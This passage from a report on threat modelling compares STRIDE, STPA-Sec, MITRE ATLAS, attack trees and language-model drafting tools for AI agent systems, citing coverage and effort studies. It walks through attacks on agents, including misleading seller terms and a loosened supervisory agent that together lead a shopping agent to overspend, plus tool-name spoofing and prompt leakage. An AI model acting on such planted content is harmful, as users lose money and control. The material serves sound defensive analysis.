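| Unbounded consumption | Requests that exhaust computing resources | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply chain | Compromised models or software from outside | No | No | No |
| Improper output handling | Other software using the model's output unchecked | No | No | No |
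| Excessive agency | More freedom to act than the model needs | No | No | No |
| System prompt leakage | The model revealing its owner's instructions | No | No | No |
| Misinformation | People or software relying on false output | No | No | No |

Together, the three methods cover four of the nine categories, the same four that ADMIn or ThreatFinderAI covers alone. These mostly concern what goes into the model or how someone queries it. None of the methods covers the model's freedom to act or what happens to its output downstream.

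Some of the gaps may look larger than they are. The AIaaS framework has no entry for prompt injection, but it includes evasion attacks, in which someone manipulates an input to change the model's behaviour. The researchers left a category empty whenever the match was unclear. They also stopped at the flows leaving the four processes, so the methods probably had less chance to reveal unsafe uses of the output elsewhere. This limit doesn't explain why excessive agency was missed, because the processes that use the model were in scope.

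The tool missed prompt leakage even though the current ATLAS covers it, with a technique for discovering a language model's system information. That technique produced one of the refund agent's threats. A tool that draws on a catalogue can leave out some of its entries or work from an old copy.

Seven of the firm's developers then read a summary of the results and rated the methods. They considered prompt injection, data poisoning and information disclosure the most valuable findings, and one said the team would not have caught leaks through cloud services on its own. They gave all three methods their lowest ratings for finding threats that involve people. But they had not used the methods, and the summary included the OWASP comparison, so their ratings are not independent evidence of the same gap.

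### STRIDE-GPT against 48 payment threats

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) analyses the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google introduced so that agents can buy things for their users. The user's authorisation is a signed record called a mandate, and other parties check the signature before money moves. The signature does not protect what the agent read beforehand, such as product descriptions, tool results and messages from other agents, so an attacker can use these to influence what the user or the agent signs without tampering with the signature.

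To find such threats, Aviv and colleagues used MAESTRO, a scheme for systems of AI agents that the Cloud Security Alliance published in 2025. It divides a system into seven layers:

- foundation models
- data operations
- agent frameworks
- deployment infrastructure
- evaluation and observability
- security and compliance
- the agent ecosystem, where agents deal with one another and with outside services

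The layer depends on what the attack exploits. Misleading text in a product catalogue belongs to the foundation-model layer because the attack relies on how the model responds to it. A falsified description of an outside tool belongs to the ecosystem layer. For each threat, Aviv and colleagues also recorded who acts, where, with what access and for what purpose. They repeated this for five ways of deploying the protocol, such as a marketplace or a tool server that buyer and seller share, and catalogued 48 threats.

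They then tested how many of these a STRIDE analysis would produce. They ran STRIDE-GPT, an open-source tool that uses a language model to write the analysis, once for each deployment. The inputs described the protocol without MAESTRO terms or examples from the catalogue. The five runs produced 124 threat scenarios.

A different language model compared each of the 48 threats with all 124 scenarios and graded any match as full or partial. A full match had to include the affected part, the failure, its effect on security and any conditions specific to the deployment. A partial match had the main failure and effect but missed or generalised some detail of the protocol. Several scenarios could jointly match one threat.

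| Family of threats | What goes wrong | Full | Partial | Missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic manipulation | The authorisation differs from what the user intended | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Authority spoofing | The system credits an approval to the wrong party | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Supply chain and trust roots | The system relies on software or a service it should not trust | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
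| State binding | An approval no longer matches the transaction, for example because someone reuses it | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Accountability | The records do not show who was responsible | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| **Total** | | **19** | **13** | **16** | **48** |

STRIDE-GPT therefore covered 32 of the 48 threats, or 67%, at least in part. Only 19, or 40%, were full matches.

STRIDE did best on authority spoofing, which is unsurprising because spoofing is one of its six threat types. It did worst on accountability, even though it also includes repudiation. Some of the accountability threats have little to do with a person denying an action. In one, a marketplace's name hides the seller who set the terms, and in another, evidence needed in a dispute is deleted under data-deletion rules. Asking about repudiation might not lead an analyst to either threat. However, each family has only 7 to 13 threats,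 so chance could explain much of the difference.

Aviv and colleagues report the misses by family and do not name the 16 threats, so it is unclear how serious they were. The study does rate each threat's severity, by averaging a standard CVSS score with a score for ten agent-specific factors, such as autonomy and memory. It then multiplies the average by 0.97 because the attacks are demonstrations rather than known incidents. For misleading text that reaches the agent before signing, the calculation is:

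0.97 × (8.3 + 6.5) / 2 ≈ 7.2

Eight threats scored 7.0 or more, the threshold for high risk. Given the counts by family, STRIDE-GPT could have found all eight or missed all eight.

All 124 STRIDE scenarios matched an entry in the catalogue, so STRIDE-GPT added nothing. This is only weak evidence that the catalogue is complete, because some of its entries are broad. The entry on misleading text covers product catalogues, messages from other agents, retrieved documents and tool results, so many narrower scenarios can match it. Both analyses also used the same description of a transaction's stages, so both could miss anything it omits.

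The researchers checked every match the judge proposed and changed only one, from full to partial. They did not check its 16 negative verdicts against the STRIDE scenarios. Two outside annotators reviewed those 16 threats and, after resolving one disagreement, agreed that all were valid and that none duplicated a threat STRIDE-GPT had found. The judge could still have overlooked a scenario that covered one of them, so the true number of misses could be lower than 16.

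The test also favoured MAESTRO, because its users had built the reference list. GPT-5.3 applied STRIDE once to each deployment. A stronger model, several runs or a person tracing attacks across boundaries might have found more. Aviv and colleagues considered two STRIDE variants for AI, the 2026 STRIDE-AI and ASTRIDE, but found no public materials for reproducing their analyses. The 67% therefore applies to ordinary STRIDE as run by one language model.

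### ATLAS against 193 multi-agent threats

In March 2026, Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 security frameworks, including ATLAS, against 193 main threats. They had generated about 1,700 candidates with a language model and grouped them into these threats, in nine categories, concentrating on threats that arise when several agents share tools, memory or authority. For each threat, a framework scored 1 for minimal guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect guidance and 3 for a direct and specific mitigation. A framework's coverage is the share of threats on which it scored at least 2.

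OWASP's top ten for agentic applications, a separate list from its one for language-model applications, came first with 65.3%. ATLAS reached 52.8%, or 102 of the 193 threats. It scored 3 on only 19 of them, which was second to the OWASP list's 28.

ATLAS had the best average of any framework for trust exploitation, in which one agent wrongly relies on another (2.09), and for the architecture of workflows (2.06). It tied for first place on injection (2.14). Nguyen and colleagues don't give its averages for the other categories, but the published figures are enough to locate a large weak area:

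- ATLAS averaged 1.532 on the 109 threats to systems in operation, which makes about 167 points.
- The seven injection threats account for 15 of those points, and the 34 trust threats for 71.
- This leaves 81 points for the other 68 threats, which concern data leakage and non-determinism, meaning that a model may respond differently to the same input.

The average for those 68 threats is about 1.19. Since every threat scores at least 1, ATLAS gave more than minimal guidance on at most 13 of them. The other frameworks also scored low. Data leakage and non-determinism had the lowest averages across all 16 frameworks, at 1.340 and 1.231.

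These scores measure written guidance rather than what an analyst would find by using it. They also favour frameworks that discuss possible threats over those that include only threats backed by evidence. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises ATLAS for relying on documented attacks instead of looking ahead. A catalogue of documented attacks will score poorly against a list of plausible threats that includes attacks nobody has yet carried out. But relying on documented attacks also gives a team more reason to take the catalogue's entries seriously.

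The 52.8% figure is also out of date because Nguyen and colleagues describe the spring 2025 release of ATLAS, which came out before MITRE added most of its techniques for agents.

### What ATLAS has added since

In April 2025, *ThreMoLIA* (2025) counted 58 techniques in ATLAS, of which only six were specific to language models. The September release notes from MITRE ATLAS describe new techniques for agents, developed with Zenity, a company that specialises in securing agents. Zenity counts 14, including sub-techniques, and calls them the first in ATLAS to focus on agents. It also links the first ATLAS update of 2026 to the growing use of agents that work across tools, memory and services.

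Some criticisms of ATLAS are already partly out of date. The gaps listed in Cisco's report included attacks on coordination between agents, content safety, and attacks that combine text with images or sound. ATLAS now includes poisoned agent context and poisoned tools, which cover part of the gap on agents. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense has also invited researchers to help extend the catalogue after its work on OpenClaw.

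Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, set out to find threats that ATLAS lacked. They assembled 93 threats: 26 from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from research papers. A language model helped them extract attack methods and weaknesses from more than 300 articles. Among the threats they report as missing are:

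- theft of commercial language models through their public interfaces
- leaks of training data that a model has memorised
- preference-guided attacks, in which an attacker uses a model's own comparisons between inputs to find one that gets around its safeguards

Whether these are missing depends on how specific an entry has to be. The spring 2025 release of ATLAS already had a general technique for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's safeguards. Foundjem and colleagues themselves assign an example of model theft to an ATLAS technique. In both cases, they found new ways to carry out attacks that ATLAS already describes more generally. The detail still matters to a defender, because a limit on the number of queries may stop one version of an attack and not another.

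*Securing AI Systems* (2025) matches attack types to ATLAS entries one by one, which makes the gaps easier to check. In June 2025 it identified five attacks without a counterpart:

| Attack | What the attacker does | In ATLAS now? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt stealing | Extracts the hidden instructions given to a model | At least partly, under discovering system information |
| Attribute inference | Works out a private fact about someone in the training data | Unclear |
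| Property inference | Works out a general feature of the training data | Unclear |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | Trains a model further so that it misbehaves | Unclear |
| Rowhammer | Disturbs computer memory to change stored data, such as a model's parameters | Unclear |

It is also unclear whether ATLAS now has a separate entry for preference-guided attacks. A team worried about any of these attacks should search the current release before relying on it. An update could add them all, because researchers can describe each attack without knowing which system it will be used on.

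### What a list can name in advance

A list can also include some interactions if it describes them in general terms. Nguyen and colleagues quote an entry from OWASP's agentic top ten about agents that present malicious actions so confidently that people approve them. Such an entry could prompt an analyst to check the refund approver's screen, but it doesn't describe what that screen shows.

OWASP's "excessive agency" category has the same limitation. Analysts can use it to look for powers that an agent does not need, but they have to know the agent's job to identify them. Adding the category to the three methods in the July study would help but would not complete the analysis.

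Combinations of threats are harder still. In one of the attacks that Aviv and colleagues demonstrated, a user asks a shopping agent to buy one camera for no more than $50:

1. An update has loosened the instructions of a second agent, which is supposed to warn the user when an authorisation goes beyond the request. It now accepts a higher limit if the circumstances seem to justify one.
2. The seller's terms say that a $50 purchase may need an authorisation of up to $80.
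3. The seller's quotation tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and does not name who will receive the money.
4. The shopping agent drafts an authorisation for up to $80 with no restriction on the recipient. The second agent gives no warning, and the user approves.
5. The seller charges $80 for the camera, and every signature is valid.

The attack needs the loosened instructions, the misleading terms and the incomplete quotation together, but the catalogue has a separate entry for each. An analyst could check each entry, rate it as a modest risk and miss their combined effect. Listing the combinations would be impractical, since 48 threats can form 103,776 ordered chains of three, most of them meaningless.

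Even an interaction with its own catalogue entry can be hard to find in a particular system. The payment catalogue includes a threat in which several agents each take a valid action, but the actions together exceed what the user wanted. Aviv and colleagues built a scanner from the catalogue and tried it on a test system with this weakness. None of the scanner's three layers detected the weakness in any of five runs.

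### Would STPA-Sec have caught these interactions?

Nobody applied STPA-Sec to the report-writing system or the payment protocol, so any answer is an inference from how the method works.

STPA-Sec would probably have caught the problem with the $80 camera. The user's approval is a control action, and approving a higher limit than the user intended is an unsafe one. The analyst would then ask what the user needs to know and where that information comes from. The user relies on the seller's explanation and on the second agent not objecting, but the second agent relied on the same explanation. This points to a check that does not depend on the seller, such as the one Aviv and colleagues recommend, in which ordinary software rejects any limit above the amount the user stated. An STPA-Sec analyst could arrive at this check without predicting the wording of the seller's terms.

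The five OWASP categories that all three methods missed would probably have had mixed results:

| Category | Would STPA-Sec lead an analyst to it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive agency | Probably | The analyst lists each command the agent can give and asks when it would be unsafe |
| Improper output handling | Probably, if the diagram shows where the output goes | The output becomes a command or feedback for another part of the system |
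| Misinformation | Probably | A false belief is a standard cause of an unsafe command |
| Supply chain | Only if the diagram includes the suppliers | The analyst examines only the controllers in the diagram |
| System prompt leakage | Probably not | A model can reveal its instructions while every command remains correct |

The July study calls for methods that show where false output could spread, who is responsible for checking it and when people rely on it too much. An STPA-Sec analyst already has to record much of this to draw the control structure and write the loss scenarios.

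Another of the payment attacks would test STPA-Sec's weakness in finding data theft. A seller's competitor runs a tool server on a platform they both use and gives one tool almost the same name as the official quotation tool. Some requests go to the competitor, which returns correct quotes but also learns the identifiers of live transactions. No command has gone wrong at this point, so STPA-Sec could easily miss the leak, as it missed the copying of the refund agent's case summaries.

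The competitor then uses an identifier to make the service that issues payment credentials perform operations the service should not perform for a seller, which is an unsafe control action. An analyst who worked back from that action might ask how the competitor got the identifier, and so discover the leak. If the competitor only wanted the information, the analyst would have no later command to work back from.

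The agents whose actions are each valid but together exceed what should be allowed would also be difficult to analyse with STPA-Sec, because its tables consider one command at a time, as Torkildson and colleagues found with their boat. The analyst would have to treat the combined authorisation as a separate command, and might not think to do so.

All these scenarios look easier to find in hindsight than they would be for a team starting from scratch. The defenders in the drone wargame used STPA-Sec on their own design and still missed 11 of the 21 attacks.

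## What each method costs in effort

Torkildson and colleagues logged the hours they spent on each step of analysing the Revolt boat with three methods. Their record covers safety and security together, and the boat had no machine-learning component.

| FMVEA | Hours | STPA with STPA-Sec | Hours | CHASSIS | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse the system as a whole | 5 | Define unacceptable losses | 7 | Elicit functions and services | 4 |
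| Select a component | 3 | Identify hazards and safety constraints | 5 | Draw use cases | 9 |
| Identify the component's functions | 10 | Draw the control structure | 30 | Draw safety misuse cases | 9 |
| Analyse failures, vulnerabilities and effects | 27 | Identify hazardous control actions | 20 | Draw security misuse cases | 9 |
| Assess risks | 10 | Identify causes and scenarios | 20 | Write final misuse cases with mitigations | 15 |
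| | | Identify mitigations | 23 | Draw misuse sequences | 8 |
| | | | | Draw failure sequences | 8 |
| | | | | Fill in the guideword table | 20.5 |
| **Total** | **55** | | **105** | | **82.5** |

STPA with STPA-Sec took almost twice as long as FMVEA. Drawing the control structure took 30 hours, and the team had spent 42 hours by the time it examined its first control action.

The totals are not directly comparable because FMVEA covered only the embedded computer, which took 50 of its 55 hours. Analysing a second component at the same rate would have brought the total to 105 hours, the same as STPA with STPA-Sec. The steps also differ, as only the STPA column has a separate entry for mitigations and only the FMVEA column has one for rating risks. Without those entries, the totals are 82 hours for STPA with STPA-Sec and 45 for FMVEA.

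The order of the analyses, however, probably reduced the time recorded for STPA-Sec. The team ran FMVEA first, so most of the time spent getting to know the boat was counted under that method, and the 105 hours may be too low for a team that starts with STPA-Sec. Torkildson and colleagues conclude only that STPA-Sec and CHASSIS "can be" more time-consuming than FMVEA, which is about as much as the figures support.

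Carreras Guzman and colleagues avoided the problem of order by using two independent teams, and DTU RiskLab reports similar effort for STPA-Extension and UFoI-E. This is consistent with scope having caused much of the gap on Revolt, but UFoI-E is also a demanding method, so the effort may have been similar only because both teams were slow.

### Correct threats per hour with STRIDE

Researchers have measured STRIDE more thoroughly, counting correct threats as well as hours. Their systems were all conventional, and none of them tested STPA-Sec.

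Student teams in the study by Scandariato and colleagues recorded an average of 25.1 person-hours on the news publisher's system. They found an average of 1.8 correct threats per hour excluding the time spent writing up, and 0.9 including it. Average precision was 0.81 and average recall 0.36, so most of the threats they listed were correct, but they missed nearly two thirds of those they could have found.

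Teams that worked longer did not find more correct threats. This is weak evidence, from only ten teams, that a later deadline would not have improved recall much. A single analyst going through every part of the diagram, without merging similar threats, would have needed up to 7 working days for the smallest diagram and up to 26 for the largest.

In the third year, four more teams analysed a version of the system that already had some security controls. Their diagrams averaged 47 elements instead of 14, and their hours rose by almost the same factor, to about 74. They found 0.5 correct threats per hour, down from 1.8, while precision fell to 0.76 and recall to 0.31.

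Other experiments give rates per hour of a whole team's time. Dividing by the number of people makes them roughly comparable:

| System | Variant of STRIDE | Correct threats per team-hour | People per team | Correct threats per person-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News publisher, first two years | Element by element | Not given | 3 to 5 | 0.9 |
| Home monitoring, original experiment | Element by element | 4.35 | About 4 | 1.1 |
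| Home monitoring, original experiment | By interaction | 3.27 | About 4 | 0.8 |
| Home monitoring, replication | Element by element | 2.5 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Home monitoring, replication | By interaction | 3.57 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Vehicle software updates | Element by element | 3 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Vehicle software updates | eSTRIDE | 2.6 | 4 | 0.7 |

The conversion to person-hours assumes that everyone worked the whole time. Even so, the rates for both students and professionals are within a factor of two of one correct threat per person-hour, which is a usable figure for a first budget.

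The number of correct threats found per hour does not account for the time needed to reject wrong ones. In the replication by Mbaka and Tuma, average precision was 0.40 for one variant and 0.43 for the other, compared with 0.62 and 0.58 in the original experiment. Strict marking explains part of this, since a threat with no description or assumption counted as wrong. But the pair with the highest hourly rate in the replication, who found ten correct threats in 55 minutes, also handed in 30 incorrect ones, so anyone using their list would have had to reject three entries out of four.

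The vehicle figures come from a study in which Tuma and colleagues gave each team of professionals at an automotive company six hours to analyse an app that updates a vehicle's control units. Productivity hardly differed, but the eSTRIDE team found eight high-priority threats and the STRIDE team found four. Some of that difference came from extra labour, since the published rates imply that four people, one of them a trainee, worked about five hours on eSTRIDE, while three people worked about four hours on STRIDE. The eSTRIDE team therefore found 0.40 high-priority threats per person-hour, and the STRIDE team found 0.33.

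The eSTRIDE team also found its important threats no sooner than the STRIDE team. It spent most of the first day's session on assets and the diagram, and ended the day with one high-priority threat, while the STRIDE team had three. Judging by the first day alone, STRIDE would have looked like the better method.

These hours exclude training. The automotive teams had a three-hour session, and Scandariato's students had three lectures of two and a half hours each. Practitioners at Microsoft usually got at most two hours of training.

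### Attack trees and ATLAS

There are far fewer measurements of the hours needed for attack trees and for reviews against ATLAS. In *Threat Modeling for Cyber-Physical System-of-Systems*, Shevchenko, Frye and Woody (2018) rate the time and effort for attack trees as "high". They give the same rating to STRIDE and to eight of the other ten methods they evaluate, so the rating is little help in choosing a method. They consider attack trees easier to use than STRIDE but say that the analysts need a high level of security expertise. An experiment by Opdahl and Sindre with 63 students suggests that people find more threats with attack trees than with misuse cases. According to Scandariato and colleagues, though, the experiment did not check whether the threats were correct, so it gives no rates comparable to those for STRIDE.

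The effort an attack tree takes depends on how far the analyst expands it. If every step had three alternatives, a tree with three levels below the root would have 27 leaves, and a fourth level would bring it to 81. Analysts rarely expand every branch, and much of the skill is in deciding which ones to skip. Skipping the wrong branch saves time, but the mistake goes unnoticed.

The effort a catalogue takes depends on its length and on how many entries survive the first pass. ATLAS had 178 techniques and sub-techniques in August 2026. If a reviewer spends two minutes deciding whether to keep each one, keeps 30, and spends 20 minutes writing up each of those, the first pass takes about six hours and the writing up another ten. These rates are invented, but they show why a good filter matters less than it seems to, because dismissing an entry is quick anyway. Keeping the review up to date should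 also take little time. ATLAS has recently gained about four techniques a month, which means about an hour of work unless the shop has changed its agent in the meantime.

### Sixteen cells and fifty-five prompts

The refund agent needed 16 cells in STPA-Sec and 55 prompts in STRIDE, which makes STPA-Sec look like the shorter job. It probably isn't.

An analyst can settle many STRIDE prompts in a sentence. For example, if someone blocks the agent's reply to a customer, the customer writes again. In STPA-Sec, the longer part of the work starts once a cell contains an unsafe control action. "The approver approves a refund that the shop does not owe" led to questions about what the approver believes, where that belief comes from, who could falsify it, and whether someone could forge the approval.

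The measured hours allow a rough comparison. On Revolt, identifying the hazardous control actions and their causes took 40 hours for four control actions, and the refund agent also has four. If 25 of the 55 prompts lead to correct threats, at the students' rate of 33 minutes each, the prompts would take about 14 hours. The refund agent is far simpler than a boat, but the STPA-Sec work would have to go almost three times as fast as it did on Revolt to match that. The 14 hours also include drawing the data-flow diagram, whereas the 40 hours exclude drawing the control structure.

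In STPA-Sec, the work grows with the number of control actions and the number of variables that decide whether each one is safe. For the approval, the analyst might list four variables: whether the parcel was damaged, whether the sender is the customer, whether the claim is within the time limit, and whether the shop has already refunded it. If each is yes or no, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations. An approver who sees only a summary may not know some of the answers, and adding "unknown" as a third value raises the number to 3⁴ = 81. The 16-cell table avoided listing every combination, but an analyst who does the same depends more on noticing the dangerous ones unaided.

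The effort STRIDE takes grows with the size of the diagram, and mostly with the number of flows. Giving the refund agent a voucher service would add one process and two flows, which means 12 more prompts. In STPA-Sec, the same change would add two commands (the agent's request for a voucher and the service's issue of it), which means eight more cells.

Including a learned component's development in the analysis adds work in both STRIDE and STPA-Sec. In STRIDE, a store of old claims, a training process and two flows connecting them to the agent would add 15 prompts. In STPA-Sec, the command to release a newly trained model would add only four table cells, but the analyst would also need to find out who gives that command, what that person knows about the new model, and what feedback comes back after the release. This requires interviews, and the analyst can't predict how long they will take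 from the number of cells.

### Drafts from language models

Language models can now draft most of these tables in minutes. The time saved depends on which steps the model performs and how much of its output a person has to correct.

*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* leaves the losses, hazards and control structure to engineers, and a model then drafts the unsafe control actions and loss scenarios. On Revolt, the steps that the framework leaves to engineers took 42 hours, and the steps that the model would draft took 40. Even if the drafts had needed no checking or correction, they would have saved less than two fifths of the 105 hours.

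The researchers tried the tool, which used GPT-4o, on an aircraft braking system from the *STPA Handbook*. Of 50 unsafe control actions it drafted, annotators familiar with STPA judged 39 (78%) correct and useful, six correct but useless, and five wrong. They judged 49 of 50 loss scenarios (98%) correct and useful.

That last figure is too high. The researchers had given the model some hazards from unrelated systems in the handbook, such as a satellite that cannot collect scientific data, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were linked to these hazards. One was "Satellite communication error prevents scientific data collection", which has nothing to do with an aircraft's brakes. The annotators marked all 22 as correct and useful. Excluding them leaves 27 correct and useful scenarios, or 54% of the 50. Some of those are the single-factor scenarios that the handbook warns against, such as an autopilot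 that malfunctions in flight. The example is also public, so the model may have seen it during training.

Long drafts also take time to review. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action, and the model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. In tests with models from five vendors, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. At five minutes each, a reviewer would need about four hours for the shortest list and 15 for the longest. Automatic checks look for vague wording, unverified standards and missing links, and the tool blocks the PDF report until someone fixes the errors or records a reason for overriding them. These checks can reject a vague constraint such as "the system should be safe", but they can't confirm a factual claim about the system, such as that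 an approver sees only a summary.

Grofsky (2025) built AegisShield, a STRIDE tool that turns a description of an application into threats, DREAD scores, mitigations and test cases in less than ten minutes. Grofsky compared this with other writers' figures of hours or days for doing STRIDE by hand, but did not time analysts on the same systems.

To measure quality, Grofsky ran the tool 30 times on each of 15 published case studies and compared the resulting 8,100 threats with those the case studies' experts had identified. A run succeeded if at least one of its threats closely matched an expert's in meaning, as measured by a similarity score. In 14 of the 15 cases, significantly more than half of the runs succeeded. This test is easy to pass, since a run produced 18 threats on average and needed only one match. About a fifth of all the threats reached the required similarity. Some of the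 rest may be valid threats that the experts missed, but a person would have to read them to find out.

AegisShield also attached an ATT&CK technique to 85.4% of its threats, but that figure does not measure how often the technique was right. The attack-tree generator by Leo and colleagues attached a technique to nearly every step in its trees, and a panel of language-model raters accepted only 29% of the matches.

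Leo and colleagues tested their tool, THREATFOREST, on seven cloud applications, including a chatbot built on generative AI. It produced about 14 trees and 240 steps per application. The panel scored the threats, trees and mitigations between 0.63 and 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, a little above "acceptable". Technique matching did best on the chatbot, at 44%. The small text-comparison model that picked the techniques was the weak point. When the main model did everything in a single request instead, the share of acceptable matches more than doubled, to 63%. The individual entries were also at least as good, but they covered less.

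The tool stops three times so that people can correct its description of the application, answer questions about it and review the threats it identifies. Leo and colleagues still require expert review before anyone uses the result. Checking 240 matches at two minutes each would take eight hours, and about 170 of them would need replacing. A team could avoid most of that work by keeping the trees and skipping the matches.

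Newer models than GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model behind THREATFOREST, are now available, so a tool built today would probably make fewer mistakes. Review time would not fall by the same proportion, because the reviewer also has to read the correct entries.

The effort of finding omissions is harder to estimate than the effort of removing irrelevant entries. A reviewer can strike out a satellite from an analysis of aircraft brakes in seconds, but nothing in a draft marks where a threat is missing. Aviv and colleagues could count the payment threats that STRIDE-GPT missed only because they had already built their own list. A team without such a list would have to do part of the analysis by hand to find out what its tool had missed.

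## Choosing, ordering and combining the methods

A team can choose a method based on what its system does and what the system's owners could lose. The table gives a starting point for six common system features.

| Feature of the system | Where to start | Why | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands move money or machinery | STPA-Sec | The analyst examines each command for harm, with or without an attack | How an attacker would bring the harm about |
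| A person approves actions | STPA-Sec | The analyst lists what the approver must know and what the approver can see | Forged approvals, which a STRIDE analyst reaches sooner |
| An agent has many tools | STPA-Sec for the tools that change something, then an attack tree | The tree shows which routes remain after the team closes one | Leaks through tools that only read data |
| Secrets sit in storage | STRIDE | Every data store gets a prompt for information disclosure | Harm from authorised actions |
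| The architecture is standard | An attack catalogue | Other people have already attacked similar systems | Whatever the team designed itself |
| Time is short | STRIDE on flows that cross a trust boundary | The analyst can start as soon as the diagram exists | Paths that run through people |

The row on stored secrets has the best evidence. Torkildson et al. and Yu et al. both found that analysts using STPA-Sec can overlook leaks, although both studies looked at conventional systems. The rows that favour STPA-Sec are based more on reasoning about how the method works.

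Most systems have several of these features. The refund agent pays out money and depends on an approver, but it also has a customer database and a log. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to look at risk both component by component and across the whole system. Tampere University's *More aspects of managing risks* explains that the component view covers technical parts and their weaknesses, while the system view covers how people, technology and organisational processes interact.

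If the shop had only one day, it could list the losses it wants to prevent in the first hour. It could then work through the 22 STRIDE prompts for the two data stores and the five flows that cross the shop's outer boundary. It could spend the last two hours on the approval command alone, because every payment depends on it. This plan skips the agent's refund request, which stays inside the boundary, so the shop should record it as unfinished work.

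The choice of method also depends on the stage of the project. Yu et al. point out that a team can use STPA-Sec while a system is still a concept with few technical documents, whereas analysing data flows requires knowing how the system processes its data. They recommend STPA-Sec to people who decide what the system should do, and data-flow analysis to engineers who design its technical structure.

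### STRIDE inside the loss scenarios

The simplest combination changes only the last step of STPA. STPA has no threat model to help analysts find loss scenarios, so *Extending STPA with STRIDE to identify cybersecurity loss scenarios* (de Souza, César and colleagues, 2020) uses the STRIDE threats to find them and derive security requirements. They tried this on one example and reported a more complete analysis. Extra prompts would normally produce a longer list of scenarios, so the result doesn't show that the combination is better than running the two methods separately.

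A small local power network shows the mechanism in detail. Kaneko, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Threat analysis using STRIDE with STAMP/STPA*, take an unsafe control action in which a speed controller tells a generator's controller to use a value outside its operating range. They then go through the STRIDE types for the speed controller:

- Spoofing: the wider grid's measuring unit poses as the local one.
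- Tampering: an attacker replaces the controller's software.
- Information disclosure: altered software leaks readable data.
- Denial of service: someone floods the controller with connections or cuts its cable.

Repudiation had no match at this level, but it did when the exercise was repeated for a Raspberry Pi, a small computer that could do the controller's job, because without a log its user could deny having misused it. The threats can also influence the choice of hardware. For example, a designer worried about spoofing might choose a device with stronger authentication instead of the Raspberry Pi.

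Only the first two threats on the list could cause the command the analyst started from. A disabled controller sends no value, and a leak doesn't change the value. The analyst should list such threats under the command or loss they do affect.

Benninghoff's slides for practitioners, *STPA-Sec* (2016), describe the same problem with a banking application that had two commands, to credit an account and to debit it. The four usual types of unsafe control action did not cover information disclosure, so Benninghoff added a fifth, "intercepted". This led to three more scenarios, such as an attacker reading a payment command.

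For the refund agent, this fifth type would cover the reply, the refund request, the approval and the payment order. It would miss the copied case summaries and the log, because the summaries are feedback and the log is a store. An analyst who extended the type to every arrow and store would in effect be doing the disclosure part of a STRIDE review.

Starting from signals instead of commands avoids some of this. In *A Novel System-Theoretic Matrix-Based Approach to Analysing Safety and Security*, Liew, Sabaliauskaite and colleagues (2021) analysed a cloud-controlled home battery and applied the four types to every signal, including measurements. They also listed signals that the system did not need. One unit was broadcasting over Bluetooth although no operation used the broadcast, so the remedy was to switch it off.

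They then ran Microsoft's threat-modelling tool on a data-flow diagram and used its output to make the causes they had already found more specific. For example, they changed "a controller might receive a signal from an illegitimate source" to "a controller might receive a replayed signal" because the tool's output included replay attacks. A designer can act on the second version because there are known defences against replay.

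A catalogue can do the same job as STRIDE. Hallajiyan and colleagues used records of known software flaws to fill in loss scenarios for medical devices with machine-learning components. They think manufacturers can do the early steps of STPA-Sec from their knowledge of the device and of clinical work, but need security expertise to explain how an attack would happen. Moving from STPA-Sec to a catalogue therefore often means handing the work to different people as well.

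One of the generated scenarios concerns the system that detects eye disease. An attacker exploits a flaw in a medical image viewer and changes the exposure of a retinal picture, causing the model to misjudge the disease. The manufacturer could respond by authenticating the image data, making the model more robust or telling hospitals not to use that viewer. The control structure alone would show that a false picture leads to a wrong diagnosis, but it would not identify the viewer.

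### Remedies that get in each other's way

Remedies from different methods can conflict. *Workflow for Conflict and Reinforcement Identification Based on STPA and STRIDE* (Carniel, Bezerra and Hirata, 2025) looks for such conflicts in a drone delivery system. It takes safety requirements from STPA and security requirements from STPA extended with STRIDE, and also considers business needs. It then examines the performance resources each remedy uses.

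Carniel and colleagues define a conflict as two mechanisms that compete for resources or need incompatible ones. A reinforcement occurs when either of two mechanisms could meet both requirements behind them, so the team needs only one. They conclude that the workflow is feasible. The drone example supports this modest claim, but it doesn't show how many conflicts an ordinary design review would have missed.

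Liew and colleagues record conflicts in eight tables. In one, each row is a remedy and each column a requirement, and the analyst marks whether the remedy helps to meet the requirement or may violate it. For the refund agent, the analyst would mark a screen showing the approver the original mail as helping to prevent wrong payments but possibly violating the requirement to pay on time, because the approver has more to read.

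The same table could save work by showing the shop which of two mechanisms to build first. A one-time number on each approval stops an attacker from replaying it, but does not stop a forgetful customer from claiming twice. A rule in the refund service that allows one full refund per order would stop both. This is not quite a reinforcement in Carniel and colleagues' sense, since only the rule meets both requirements.

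### Data flows in place of commands

STPA-DFSec is the 2021 form of the data-flow analysis that its designers tested on a smartphone car key, in which functions such as encrypting data take the place of commands. Yu et al. compared the results with those from ordinary STPA-Sec:

| STPA-Sec | STPA-DFSec |
|---|---|
| Someone maliciously modifies the phone's software, so the phone does not register correctly | The encryption function is bypassed but reports success; a forged key replaces the valid one; an attacker changes the encryption algorithm |
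| The phone registers, but its account name and password leak because the phone or server does not protect them or someone listens in | The transmission function has too little protection against leaks, or someone monitors the channel |

The table's last entry comes from Yu et al.'s general examples of the method, not from the car key. In the first row, one broad STPA-Sec scenario corresponds to three narrower ones. Conversely, one fault in the encryption function can appear in several STPA-Sec scenarios, because registering, logging in and locking the door all depend on that function.

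Yu et al. say their version complements STPA-Sec rather than replacing it. Neither version ranks its scenarios, and Yu et al. suggest using an existing scoring scheme to rank them.

### Attack trees that pass through the control loop

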